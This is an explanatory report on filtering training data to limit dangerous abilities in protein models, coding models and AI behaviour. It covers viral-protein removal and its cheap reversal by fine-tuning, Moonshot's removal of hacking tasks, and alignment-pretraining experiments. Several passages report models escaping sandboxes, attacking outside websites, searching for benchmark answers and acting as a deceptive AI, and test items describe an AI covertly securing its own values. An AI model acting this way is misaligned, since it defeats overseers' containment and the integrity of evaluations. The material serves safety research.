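ESM3 is a model trained on billions of proteins, and its largest version has 98 billion parameters, according to Biohub's *ESM3*. Its developer, EvolutionaryScale, published a small version, ESM3-open, trained without data related to viruses. The company also left out some proteins from organisms on a US government list of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and filtered potentially harmful keywords from the part of the model that describes what a protein does. Maiwald and colleagues report that the exclusions made ESM3-open substantially worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins but hardly affected its predictions for other proteins.

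Evo 2 was trained on 9 trillion letters of DNA, according to *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026). Its developers left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including people, other animals, plants and fungi. They kept bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria, which is why the model could help design them. Arc Institute reports that the exclusion weakened the model's predictions about human viruses. In adversarial tests, the sequences it generated for proteins from dangerous viruses were "effectively random".

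Those tests covered the model as Arc released it. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (2025), Black, Hanke and colleagues fine-tuned Evo 2 on viruses that infect humans to test whether someone could restore the missing ability. According to a summary of the results in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), the retrained model was better than the original at predicting human viruses it had not seen. It also became better at identifying variants of the Covid-19 virus that escape immunity, though it was still only modestly better than guessing.

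No unfiltered Evo 2 was available to compare with the retrained model, so the experiment couldn't measure how much of the lost ability had come back. In a hypothetical case where retraining raised the filtered model's score from 50 to 60, the safeguard would be almost gone if an unfiltered model would have scored 62, but mostly intact if it would have scored 90.

### Training the same models with and without viruses

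To fill that gap, Maiwald and colleagues trained filtered and unfiltered versions of the same models from scratch in a study published on 26 October 2026. They used the ESM-2 design at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Each model trained for 150,000 steps of about 2 million tokens, or about 315 billion tokens in total. A token is roughly one amino acid.

The researchers built four filtered datasets, each removing everything that the narrower ones removed and more:

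- proteins from viruses that infect humans, or 0.11% of the database entries
- proteins from all viruses that infect eukaryotes
- proteins from all viruses
- proteins from all viruses, plus non-viral proteins that closely resemble them, or 4.8% of the entries.

The last dataset addresses the risk that a model might learn what viral proteins look like from their non-viral relatives. To save money, the researchers trained the 3-billion-parameter model only on the two broadest filtered datasets and the unfiltered one.

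They tested each model in three ways. The first was to predict hidden letters in proteins kept out of training, measured by loss (the logarithm of perplexity, as in the toxicity experiments). The second was to rank mutations from least to most damaging and compare the ranking with laboratory measurements, using Spearman's correlation:

correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of mutations and d is the difference between a mutation's two ranks. Identical rankings give 1, unrelated ones about 0 and opposite ones −1. In the third test, the researchers trained a simple classifier on the model's internal numbers to identify pairs of amino acids that are far apart on the chain but touch when the protein folds.

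Filtering changed the loss on non-viral proteins by no more than 0.008, which is negligible, but it made every model worse at predicting hidden letters in viral proteins. At 3 billion parameters, the average correlation for viral mutations fell by 0.124. That is a large share of the original correlation, because ESM-2 is not good at viral mutations even without filtering. Results from a follow-up test on some of the viral proteins imply that the unfiltered model scored only about 0.26.

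Contact prediction changed less. With all viral proteins removed from the training data, the largest model's precision fell by 2.8 percentage points on viral proteins and rose by 0.6 points on others.

### One family of viruses accounts for most of the loss

The average combines very different results for different viruses. Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about 77.5% of the largest model's total loss in predicting hidden letters, counting only families with at least 20 test sequences. The unfiltered model also predicted retroviruses best, with a loss of 1.05, compared with 1.64 on the next best family. In perplexity, that is like choosing among about three equally likely letters instead of about five.

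Mutation prediction followed a similar pattern. The correlation fell by 0.342 for retroviruses and by 0.294 for the family that includes dengue, though the second figure comes from only three sets of measurements and could be due to chance. These two families account for nine of the 31 viral sets but about three quarters of the total decline. For the family that includes influenza, the correlation fell by only 0.018 across nine sets.

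The unfiltered model had probably learned little about predicting influenza mutations, so the filter had little to remove. A failure to remove what the model had learned about influenza would be alarming, but it is a less likely explanation. Filtering tended to reduce performance more on viral families that the unfiltered model predicted better. The study therefore gives little evidence of how filtering would affect a model that was good at predicting influenza mutations.

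The narrowest filter, which removed only human viruses, had much of the effect of the broadest one. At 650 million parameters, it raised the loss on viral proteins by 0.102, compared with 0.161 for the broadest filter. The broadest filter removed about 42 times as many entries and had about 1.6 times the effect, though its extra benefit grew in larger models. Filtering mainly affected the viral families it removed, so a model never trained on one family didn't become much worse at the others.

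### Why larger models lose more

Filtering can only take away what a model would have learned from the removed data. The smallest ESM-2 model learns so little about viral mutations that removing viral sequences from its training data made no clear difference to its predictions. A bigger model would have learned much more from the same sequences, so filtering them out has a larger effect.

Maiwald and colleagues measured this by comparing how much each kind of model improved between the smallest and largest sizes. On viral mutations, the correlation rose by 0.196 in the unfiltered models and by 0.071 in models trained without viral proteins:

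share of the usual improvement = 0.071 ÷ 0.196 = about 36%

On non-viral proteins, the filtered models got 99% of the usual improvement. The 36% figure is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 13% to 60%, but even the top of that range is far below 99%.

The remaining 36% must come from other proteins, since the filtered models had trained on no viral ones. How much carries over seems to depend on what the model is predicting. In the two largest models, filtering did less harm to predictions of whether a mutated virus's proteins would stay stable than to predictions of how well the virus would function or multiply. Stability probably depends more on physical rules that all proteins share.

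The researchers trained each model only once, so chance may have affected some of the differences between sizes. They also trained for far fewer steps than the 500,000 used for the original ESM-2. In the two largest models, the gap on viral proteins was still widening when training ended, which suggests longer training would have made the filter look more effective.

### Selective but cheap to reverse

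Further training on the missing viral sequences restored the models' average performance at predicting both hidden letters and mutations. Restoring the largest model's ability to predict hidden letters was the most expensive case, with computing costs of $47 to $79. By the same conversion, restoring mutation prediction cost about $16 to $23. Reversing the text filter in *Deep Ignorance* would also cost less than $100.

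The recovered model still performed slightly worse than the unfiltered model on some sets of mutation measurements, and its predictions for non-viral proteins got a little worse. But someone who wanted the viral ability back would probably accept those losses.

A safeguard is selective if it removes the dangerous ability and leaves the model's other abilities intact, and durable if it is difficult or expensive to undo. Filtering viral proteins was fairly selective in this study, but it wasn't durable.

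Removing only viral proteins from the training data makes them easier to relearn. The filtered model has still learned much about how proteins fit together, and viral proteins follow many of the same rules, so retraining only has to supply what is special about viruses and goes much faster than training a new model. Making the model worse at all proteins might slow the relearning, but it would also ruin the model for people who use it for other work.

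Some of the ability came back even without viral data. The researchers fine-tuned the largest filtered model on laboratory measurements from non-viral proteins, which closed 63% of its original gap with the unfiltered model in mutation prediction on one group of viral tests and 33% on another. The unfiltered model also improved with this training, so it stayed ahead. Harmless fine-tuning had no such effect in *Deep Ignorance*, but that study used unrelated Wikipedia articles, whereas these measurements taught the protein model the task itself.

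The cost of recovery rose with model size, from about $14 or $15 at 650 million parameters to $47 to $79 at 3 billion. Larger models learned faster from each retraining step, but they started further behind and needed more data overall. Glarou and Jaggi, discussed in the previous section, found that undoing document filtering took slightly less text as their models grew, so the trend may depend on the kind of model or how researchers measure recovery.

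Maiwald and colleagues suggest that cost could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. If cost rose in proportion to the number of parameters, restoring a model the size of the largest ESM3, which has 98 billion, would cost about $1,500 to $2,600. This very rough extrapolation from two model sizes suggests that computing cost alone would not stop a determined group.

A user might be able to get around the filtering without retraining the model. Some protein models look up related sequences as they run, and Maiwald and colleagues warn that filtering may protect less in those models. According to Arc Institute, other researchers found that Evo 2 can learn from examples in its prompt. The ESM-2 study didn't test either route. It also didn't measure whether any of its models could help someone cause harm, and there is no accepted way to convert a change in correlation into a change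 in that risk.

### Restricting dangerous data at its source

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues hoped that suitable retraining data would be hard to collect. This is less likely for protein models, because most of the relevant sequences are already public. One response is to control new data before it reaches any developer.

Bloomfield, Black and colleagues proposed this in *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Science, February 2026). More than 100 researchers had already endorsed controls on biological data in principle, after a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on the safety of early genetic engineering. The proposal sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs). The name imitates laboratory biosafety levels, but the two systems are unrelated. The table simplifies the version in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*.

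| Level | Kind of data | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | The vast majority of biological data | No restrictions |
| BDL-1 | Sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with records of use and download limits |
| BDL-2 | Data on traits such as host range, in viruses that could cause animal pandemics | Verified identity |
| BDL-3 | Data on traits such as transmissibility, in viruses likely to infect humans | Approval of the intended use |
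| BDL-4 | Data on variants more dangerous than known natural ones, in viruses that could cause human pandemics | Screening before access |

At the top two levels, the data would stay in a trusted research environment. Scientists send their code to a secure computer that holds the data, and only checked results leave it. OpenSAFELY in England already lets researchers study health records this way. A model trained on the most hazardous data would have to stay inside too, since anyone with a copy of its parameters would have much of what it learned from the data.

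One argument for controlling data is that producing biological data takes laboratories, money and expertise, while computing power and code are widely available, so a rule on data would have to cover fewer places. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) adds that nobody can recall high-risk data once it is on the open web. Filtering by developers is also voluntary. According to Newsmax, Jassi Pannu, who co-wrote the proposal, pointed out that outsiders could fine-tune a filtered model on public data.

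The ESM-2 results offer some support for restricting viral data. If a model needs data from a viral family to perform well on that family, restricting the data should help keep models weak there. But the study removed sequences, whereas the upper BDLs mostly cover functional data, meaning measurements of what a virus or its mutations do.

Bloomfield and colleagues give functional data a higher level than sequences because living cells are so complicated that a genome alone may not show how a virus behaves. They concede that some models already predict from sequences alone how well viruses will function. If models become good enough at this, the framework will need revising, because sequences would be more dangerous than their low level implies.

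### Objections to restricting the data

The rules would cover only new data, so they would not have prevented any of the retraining in the ESM-2 study, which used public sequences. The proposal's value depends on how much of the most dangerous data scientists have yet to produce. There may be a lot, because methods for measuring thousands of mutations at once are advancing quickly. However, the proposal's authors acknowledge that researchers still need to test which kinds of data matter most.

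Open-science advocates worry instead that restricting data could slow research and make it harder for other scientists to check. US guidance calls for federally funded researchers to use open repositories, with exceptions for sensitive data, according to the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025). The proposal acknowledges the value of openness and describes the data it would restrict as a narrow band.

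However, BDL-1 as drafted is fairly broad. It covers new sequences from any virus that infects a eukaryote, so a botanist studying a tomato virus would have to use managed access. The ESM-2 study suggests a narrower rule might achieve much of the benefit, since at 650 million parameters, removing only human viruses had nearly two thirds of the effect of the broadest filter. But the broadest filter's advantage grew with model size, and animal viruses sometimes jump to people.

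Delay may be the most serious drawback. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* says that US committees take months to consider requests for human genetic data, and that scientists can rarely appeal a refusal. It therefore proposes an independent Pathogen Data Board with clear rules, guaranteed deadlines and a right of appeal. The rules would apply to private laboratories as well as those with government grants. Small laboratories would also need public money to help pay for the secure computers.

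A pandemic would test those deadlines. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a largely sympathetic post from the University of Virginia, notes that scientists shared the first genome of the COVID-19 virus on 10 January 2020. Companies were using early data to design vaccines before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Much of the research on how the virus entered cells and escaped antibodies might have fallen under BDL-3 or BDL-4.

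The proposal would lift restrictions during an outbreak, but the post argues that an expert panel might have had to decide whether to lift them before anyone knew how serious the outbreak was. An automatic exception for any new human virus would avoid the delay. But it would also release some of the data the system was designed to protect, and nobody could withdraw that data after the outbreak ended.

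Restrictions in one country would do little if laboratories elsewhere published the same measurements, so Bloomfield and colleagues want other countries to adopt similar rules. Even then, governments and companies could train models on their own private data. *The time window before biological AI spreads* warns that outsiders without access to a model's training data can't easily judge what the model can do.

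Governments could also control access to the models. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) describes a proposal from NTI, a security organisation, to vary access to biological AI tools according to their risk. This could protect against misuse of data that is already public, because an outsider can't retrain a model on that data without the model's parameters. But developers of the riskiest tools would have to stop publishing those parameters, and Evo 2 alone has already had more than 100,000 downloads.

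## Removing hacking tasks from a coding model

Developers can find viral proteins in a database by their labels, but computer code has no such labels, and the same code may help a model repair a program or break into one. The Chinese company Moonshot nevertheless tried to remove hacking from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model launched in October 2026. It also trained a comparable version with hacking left in and published the scores of both, which commercial developers rarely do.

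### What Moonshot took out

According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the company made K3.1 Pro by giving its earlier model, Kimi K3, far more reinforcement learning on hundreds of kinds of work. As this training grew, the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws, although nobody had set out to teach it that. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, a commentary on the launch, Maier (2026) explains that Moonshot traced the ability to security material in its mid-training text (mid-training comes between pretraining and training on particular tasks) and to security tasks among its reinforcement learning environments.

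Moonshot removed the security material from both stages but kept ordinary programming and debugging, according to *Модель Kimi K3.1 Pro научилась ломать Linux без спроса* (Antipov, 2026).

Both stages come after pretraining, so K3.1 Pro probably kept whatever K3 had learned about hacking from its pretraining text. That may have made removing the hacking tasks less effective, because Rathi and Radford found that filtering works much less well when it starts late.

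Moonshot wanted its model to have some security knowledge. Its stated aim, quoted in AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), was to avoid open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The company argued that a freely available model could help organisations check their own software, including old systems that get little attention.

Other Chinese developers were restricting their models at the time. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent reduced the hacking ability of its Hy4 model and Alibaba kept the weights of its newest flagship model private. In October, the Chinese government had proposed banning the export of AI tools that could attack critical infrastructure.

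### The fall from 90.5% to 81%

Moonshot measured the effect with an internal test called xdev-bench-hard, which it built from real flaws in widely used software. The model receives the program, its source code and a short hint. It must then write an exploit, meaning code that takes advantage of the flaw, and use it to run its own commands in an isolated environment. A task counts as solved if the model succeeds within three attempts.

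*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives scores for two other open-weight models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1-Flash. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, lists both models and GLM-5.3.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
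| GLM-5.3 | 57.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

The removal doubled K3.1 Pro's failures, from 9.5% of tasks to 19%. But the released model still solved nearly nine tasks for every ten that the other version solved, and it was far ahead of K3. Most of the improvement since K3 survived:

share of the improvement kept = (81.0 − 33.3) ÷ (90.5 − 33.3) = 47.7 ÷ 57.2 = about 83%

Removing hacking tasks appears to have reduced the targeted ability much less than removing viral proteins did. Protein models trained without viruses kept only about 36% of the usual improvement at predicting viral mutations. The comparison is rough because the protein models improved by getting larger, while K3.1 Pro improved through more training.

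Allowing three attempts makes the gap harder to interpret. If every task were equally difficult and each attempt had the same chance p of success, then:

chance of solving a task within three attempts = 1 − (1 − p)³

A score of 90.5% would correspond to a 54% chance of success per attempt, and a score of 81% to a 43% chance. By this estimate, the removal cut the success rate of a single attempt by about a fifth, twice the relative fall in the published score. However, a user could make up the difference by allowing five attempts per task instead of three, which would raise the released model's score to about 94%. Real tasks vary in difficulty, and a model that can't do a task at all will fail however often it tries, so these figures only illustrate how much the number of attempts matters.

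The test also looks very small. All five scores fit a test of 21 tasks, with the models solving 19, 18, 17, 12 and 7 of them. If that is its size, the removal lowered K3.1 Pro's score by two tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A test of 42 tasks would also fit, but only if all five models happened to solve an even number.

Moonshot had not published the test at launch, and AsiaOne noted that nobody had independently verified the results.

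### Tests after the weights came out

Moonshot had promised to publish the weights by 4 November. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* dates the release to Wednesday 4 November, and IT之家 dates it to 5 November, probably because of the time difference. The licence allows users to modify and fine-tune the model.

Colville reports in *Closing in on Mythos 5* that Artificial Analysis, an independent evaluator, later gave K3.1 Pro the highest score of any open-weight model on its own cybersecurity benchmarks. The model refused none of the questions on safety grounds. So K3.1 Pro had little refusal training to back up the removal of hacking tasks, at least on these questions.

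DeepSeek's model had come out ahead in Moonshot's own test. If Artificial Analysis is right, Moonshot did extend the frontier for models that anyone can download, though perhaps not for all models. Moonshot defends itself by saying that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. But an equally skilled open model carries more risk of misuse, because nobody can monitor its users. The lag may also be small. Colville notes that Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's strongest models at hacking, was only three percentage points ahead on one key benchmark.

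IT之家 also lists results on two public benchmarks but doesn't name who ran them. K3.1 Pro scored 74.7% on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets towards exploiting 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. When British and American government testers ran the same benchmark in July, K3 scored 32.2% and the leading US models averaged 76.2%. If the conditions were similar, K3.1 Pro roughly matched those models' level from three months earlier.

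K3.1 Pro scored only 20.7% on ExploitGym, which tests models on 898 security flaws. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) cites an estimate from the benchmark's creators that a model can take full control through only 60% to 70% of them. Even with the rest excluded, K3.1 Pro would have succeeded on about a third. Antipov had warned at launch that a score of 81% on prepared tasks doesn't mean the model can break into eight programs out of ten, and the lower ExploitGym score supports his warning.

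None of these tests measures what the removal achieved, because that requires a comparison with a version trained with the hacking tasks left in. The experiments with Evo 2, the genome model, had the same limitation. Moonshot could allow this comparison by giving a trusted tester, such as a government institute, access to both versions.

It is also unknown how hard the lost skill would be to restore. Restoring a protein model's knowledge of viruses cost less than $100, but K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, over 900 times as many as the largest model in that study. IT之家 reports that the model's files take up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 compressed, which is far more than an ordinary home computer can handle. Retraining a model that large would cost too much for many individuals, but not for a well-funded group. Such a group could also aim higher than 90.5% by training the model on far more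 hacking tasks than Moonshot used.

### Why practice at coding teaches hacking

Epoch AI distinguishes two skills that an attacker needs: finding a weakness in a program and writing an exploit for it. People who maintain software need the first skill as much as attackers do. To fix a crash, a programmer has to work out which input causes it and what the program does next, and an attacker starts from the same information.

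Exploit writing is useful to defenders, which makes it harder to separate from ordinary coding than it looks. A programmer can fix most faults without attacking anything, but automated tools often report weaknesses that don't exist, and somebody has to check each report. Epoch AI found that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model released to selected organisations in April 2026, raised few false alarms, and suggested this was partly because it could write exploits to confirm that a flaw was real.

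Both skills also draw on abilities that coding practice builds. A model that fixes faults in large projects learns to read unfamiliar code, test a guess, interpret an error message and try again. Moonshot concluded that a model gets better at security tasks as it gets better at programming, debugging and carrying out longer chains of action, even when nobody trains it to hack. This is an example of reconstruction, because the model rebuilds the skill from the coding practice that Moonshot kept.

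The design of the test probably also made the removal matter less. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* worked by withholding facts, but Moonshot's test supplies the source code and a hint, so a model that has never read about a particular flaw can still get most of the facts it needs. The removal might have made more difference if the test had given no hint or had required the model to find the flaw itself.

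A stricter filter could also have dropped debugging tasks, but coding is a large part of what Moonshot sells. By Moonshot's own figures, K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, ahead of 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Without debugging tasks, the model might have lost that lead, and it would have been less useful for repairing old software, which Moonshot gave as a reason for releasing it. Jerry Wei made a similar objection to filtering biology at Anthropic.

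Colville concludes that filtering slows the growth of hacking ability but doesn't stop it while coding skills keep improving. Moonshot's results fit this, although a test of perhaps 21 tasks can't show how much filtering slows that growth.

### Where Claude Mythos Preview's skills came from

In April 2026, Anthropic gave an explanation much like Moonshot's, stating that Mythos Preview's hacking skills had emerged from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. If so, leaving hacking tasks out of training isn't enough to keep a model from gaining such skills.

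A rival explanation is that Anthropic trained the model directly on hacking tasks. Such tasks suit reinforcement learning very well because checking whether an attack worked is much easier than devising one, so software can score attempts. There are plenty of programs to practise on, and a company that trains coding agents already has isolated computers for them to work in. The model also improved most at hacking, less at coding and less still in most other areas, and sudden gains in one skill often come from training aimed at that skill. This evidence is all circumstantial, and none of it comes from inside knowledge of Anthropic's training.

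Epoch AI's analysis confirms the jump in cybersecurity ability. It combined about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. Most of those benchmarks measure exploit writing. The evidence of a jump in finding flaws was weaker. Companies with access to the model found many more flaws, but they were also spending much more on the search.

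General progress can produce sudden gains on long tasks, so a jump like this doesn't prove that Anthropic trained for it. Suppose an attack takes 20 steps and fails if any step fails. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete about 12% of attacks. At 97% per step, it will complete about 54%. A modest gain in reliability at ordinary coding would then show up as a large gain in hacking.

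The most direct evidence would be a list of the environments Anthropic used, with scores from before and after it introduced any that involved hacking. A developer could also distinguish between the explanations by training two copies of one pretrained model for the same length of time, one with hacking tasks and the other with additional ordinary coding tasks instead. If both copies became about equally good at exploits, general progress would be enough to explain the skill.

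Moonshot's two versions of K3.1 Pro come close to that experiment, and they give Anthropic's explanation limited support. The version trained without security tasks still scored 81%, up from K3's 33.3%. But the two versions don't show what Anthropic did, and both started from a model whose pretraining data probably included text about hacking. The version with security tasks was trained on them only as part of a broad mixture. A developer who trained a model heavily on hacking might see a much larger gain, and then both explanations could be partly true.

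If special training produced most of Mythos Preview's hacking skill, developers could considerably limit models' hacking ability by agreeing not to train for it. If the skill comes with being good at coding, they would have to control access to the finished model instead.

### Did Kimi K3 learn from filtered answers?

Kimi K3's training may have left out hacking tasks by accident. In July 2026, it came close to the best US models on popular benchmarks but did much worse at hacking. The UK AI Security Institute and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) jointly tested it. K3 didn't gain full control through any of the 41 flaws in ExploitBench, while the leading US models did so through 20. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, and the US models reached 28.5.

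The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* conjectures that the gap may come from distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic's safety classifiers block advanced requests for help with attacks, so they would also filter the training data another company collects from Claude, leaving plenty of programming but very few exploits. A model trained on those answers could pick up Claude's general skills but not its hacking skills.

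The conjecture depends on a disputed allegation by Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's Fable model to improve K3. Even if the allegation is true, Claude's answers may have made up too little of K3's training data to leave such a gap.

Even if the accusation is true, the explanation doesn't account for K3's lag in mathematics, which The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* also reports. A classifier that blocks hacking requests wouldn't have removed the mathematics. Distillation may leave a model weak at difficult work in general, even without a filter.

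K3 also showed some strength in hacking. It did better than GLM-5.2, another Chinese open-weight model, on both government tests, and it completed the whole network attack in one run out of ten. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, found K3 substantially more reliable over long sessions than the open-weight models the company had tested before.

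K3.1 Pro is the best reason to doubt The Decoder's conjecture. Moonshot made it by training K3 much further on data from which it had removed the security material, yet the model's score on the company's test more than doubled. A lack of hacking examples therefore can't have been the only thing holding K3 back. Even if the conjecture is right, the accidental filter kept Moonshot's models weak at exploits for only about three months.

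### Pausing risky environments during training

Moonshot removed hacking tasks because of what people might do with the finished model, but a developer may also remove them because of what the model might do during training. Ding and Anderson report that Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed incidents in the summer of 2026 in which their models got past security controls and attacked outside websites. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, describes a pause in the company's higher-risk reinforcement learning environments.

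Suppose an environment rewards an agent for breaking into a practice server. If the environment isn't fully isolated, the agent may reach a real server, and the training will reward it for the same behaviour. Removing the environment prevents that accident without anyone having to find the flaw in the isolation first.

But the model also misses what the environment would have taught it. That means less practice at hacking, which a developer may welcome, and possibly less practice at restraint, such as noticing that a server is outside its assignment and leaving it alone. Developers can teach restraint most directly in environments where going out of bounds is possible and tempting, and those are the ones most likely to count as high-risk.

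Moonshot's results make this gap more worrying. If ordinary coding tasks build most of the skill needed for an attack, a model will keep improving at attacks while the riskiest environments are switched off. It could finish training with much of the ability to escape a restricted area but little experience of being corrected for trying.

Whether the missing practice would have helped depends on what the training environment rewards. An agent that earns points for every successful break-in and loses none for attacking the wrong target may learn that boundaries don't matter, so pausing that environment could improve its behaviour. A developer could check this by training two copies of a model, one with the environment and one without, and counting how often each leaves its assigned area in a sealed test.

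Pausing training also doesn't prevent accidents in testing. Kimi K3 broke out of a test environment at the UK AI Security Institute, and Constantin reports that it searched online for a benchmark's answers. Developers have to run such tests to learn what a model can do, so they need secure sandboxes even if they remove every hacking task from training. With these, they could resume training in some of the paused environments, perhaps with an overseer like the Blocker in the Atari experiments, though the overseer might miss an unfamiliar kind of attack.

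## Removing examples of misbehaving AI

Moonshot removed hacking tasks to limit what its model could do. Developers can also remove examples of misbehaving AI to change how a model tends to behave, though O'Brien and colleagues suspected this would work less well than removing knowledge. These examples include writing about hostile AI, from science fiction to safety research. They also include the bad outputs of earlier models, since developers often train new models on text generated by older ones.

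### The self-fulfilling misalignment hypothesis

A chatbot replies by predicting what an AI assistant would write next. The model bases that prediction partly on its training text about AI, much of which describes machines that deceive people or resist being switched off. The model may then deceive people because it has learned to predict that an AI would. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

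*Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, an article from the AI news site Transformer, describes a small demonstration. Researchers fine-tuned a model on statements saying that a company called Latent AI makes a chatbot called Pangolin, and that Pangolin answers in German. When a prompt told the model that it was Latent's AI, it replied in German. The article also reports that, while training Claude 4, Anthropic found that the model sometimes took on the character of a deceptive AI, probably because it had been trained on transcripts from Anthropic's own published research. Anthropic had to take extra steps to remove the behaviour.

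Alexander Turner, a DeepMind researcher who studies the idea, told Transformer that it was still "pretty hypothetical", though he thinks the mechanism is probably real. He noted that much of the misbehaviour seen in AI systems closely matches what safety researchers had predicted online. Models may have learned it from the predictions, the predictions may have been right, or researchers may look mainly for what they expect to find. A science fiction writer who commented on the article argued that the predictions were right because gaining power and avoiding shutdown help with almost any goal, so a capable system could work out their value without reading about them.

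### Filtering out hostile AI and adding well-behaved AI

Cameron Tice and colleagues, from Geodesic Research and several other institutions, describe *Alignment Pretraining* as the first controlled study of the hypothesis. They compared models with 6.9 billion parameters that differed mainly in the text about AI they were trained on. One was the unfiltered model from *Deep Ignorance*, with some further training.

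For the filtered model, the researchers used a word list to remove any document that contained a term such as "HAL 9000", "OpenAI" or "large language models", and any that mentioned an intelligent machine together with a word such as "dangerous" or "manipulates". This removed 9.3% of the pretraining documents. They designed the list to catch all 230 of their labelled examples of hostile machines and similar characters, so catching those doesn't show how many others it missed. The list also removed some harmless text, including a podcast transcript that was mostly an advertisement for a course on networking.

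To test the models, the researchers used Claude to help write 4,174 questions, each with one good and one bad course of action. In one question, an AI designing its successor can either make it follow the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values. The bad option always offers the AI some advantage, such as more resources or avoiding shutdown.

The researchers based 2,671 of the questions on articles and podcasts. For each of these, they had other language models write about 2,800 documents in which an AI faced a similar choice and chose well, and a similar number in which it chose badly. They added one set or the other to the training data of further models, where it made up about 1% of the text. The remaining 1,503 questions came from a textbook and had no matching documents, so the researchers could use them to test whether the effect carried over to new situations.

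The table shows how often each model chose the bad option. The last two columns give the results on the article questions after fine-tuning and preference training, which included refusals.

| Training data | Article questions | Textbook questions | After later training | After later training, when told to be helpful, honest and harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 35% | 34% |
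| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 31% | 28% |
| Unfiltered, plus bad AI conduct | 51% | 40% | 27% | 21% |
| Unfiltered, plus good AI conduct | 9% | 6% | 13% | 9% |
| Filtered, plus good AI conduct | 4% | 4% | 16% | 7% |

Before later training, removing text about AI lowered the rate by 14 percentage points on the article questions, and adding good examples lowered it by 36. Doing both lowered it by another five points, but most of that advantage disappeared after later training. Tice and colleagues concluded that filtering added too little to justify the work and the risk of losing useful text.

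The evidence that ordinary writing about AI makes models worse is less clear. A model that guessed would choose the bad option half the time, so the unfiltered model, at 45%, barely preferred the good option. It was also the most likely to favour an answer because of its position in the list. The researchers asked every question with the answers in both orders, so a model with this bias would score closer to 50% whatever writing about AI it was trained on. That could explain part of the gap between the unfiltered and filtered models. The filter also removed neutral and favourable writing about AI, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of writing about misbehaving AI.

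The benefit of the good examples is too large for these explanations to account for, though the documents closely resembled the test. The textbook questions had no documents written for them, but they covered similar dilemmas. The researchers also tried less closely related stories. These were classic novels rewritten to include a kind AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck has a steadfast AI companion, and they helped much less than documents about specific dilemmas. The researchers suspected that too much of the text was plot and scenery, or that a model of this size couldn't apply lessons from everyday kindness to a choice about seizing power.

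### What survives later training

Tice and colleagues tried four versions of the instructions given to the finished model. Depending on the version, filtering kept 30% to 70% of its original advantage over the unfiltered model, and adding good examples kept 61% to 81%. The benefit of the good examples also survived further fine-tuning on 728 million tokens of programming and multiple-choice questions.

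The model trained on extra stories of bad conduct was the worst before later training, but afterwards it did better than the unfiltered model. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour made that behaviour easier to correct in later training, as in the experiments with text from 4chan.

The timing of that exposure mattered. When the researchers added the stories of bad conduct only during the last 1% of the original training, the model chose the bad option 74% of the time, well above chance. After later training, it did so 43% of the time even when told to be helpful, honest and harmless, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. This is the study's strongest evidence that such writing can cause lasting harm, but the stories were concentrated and came just before the later training began.

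Adding half a billion tokens of good examples at the end also reduced the rate, to 1% before later training and 15% afterwards, so a developer could add them to an existing model. The researchers estimated that the computing to train a whole model cost about $35,000, while writing a billion tokens of examples cost about $500.

Better later training might achieve much the same result. OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, open models of similar size that were trained more thoroughly elsewhere, chose the bad option 8% and 13% of the time when told to be helpful, honest and harmless. The safety examples Tice and colleagues used covered topics such as abuse and dangerous requests, but not the dilemmas in their test. They also trained each model only once, and a choice between two written options is weak evidence of what an AI agent would do over hours of work.

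### The cost of not knowing about AI failures

A model that has never read about deceptive AI may fail to recognise it. This matters because developers use models to monitor other models and to help with safety research. Models trained on less toxic text became worse at detecting abuse, and the same could happen here.

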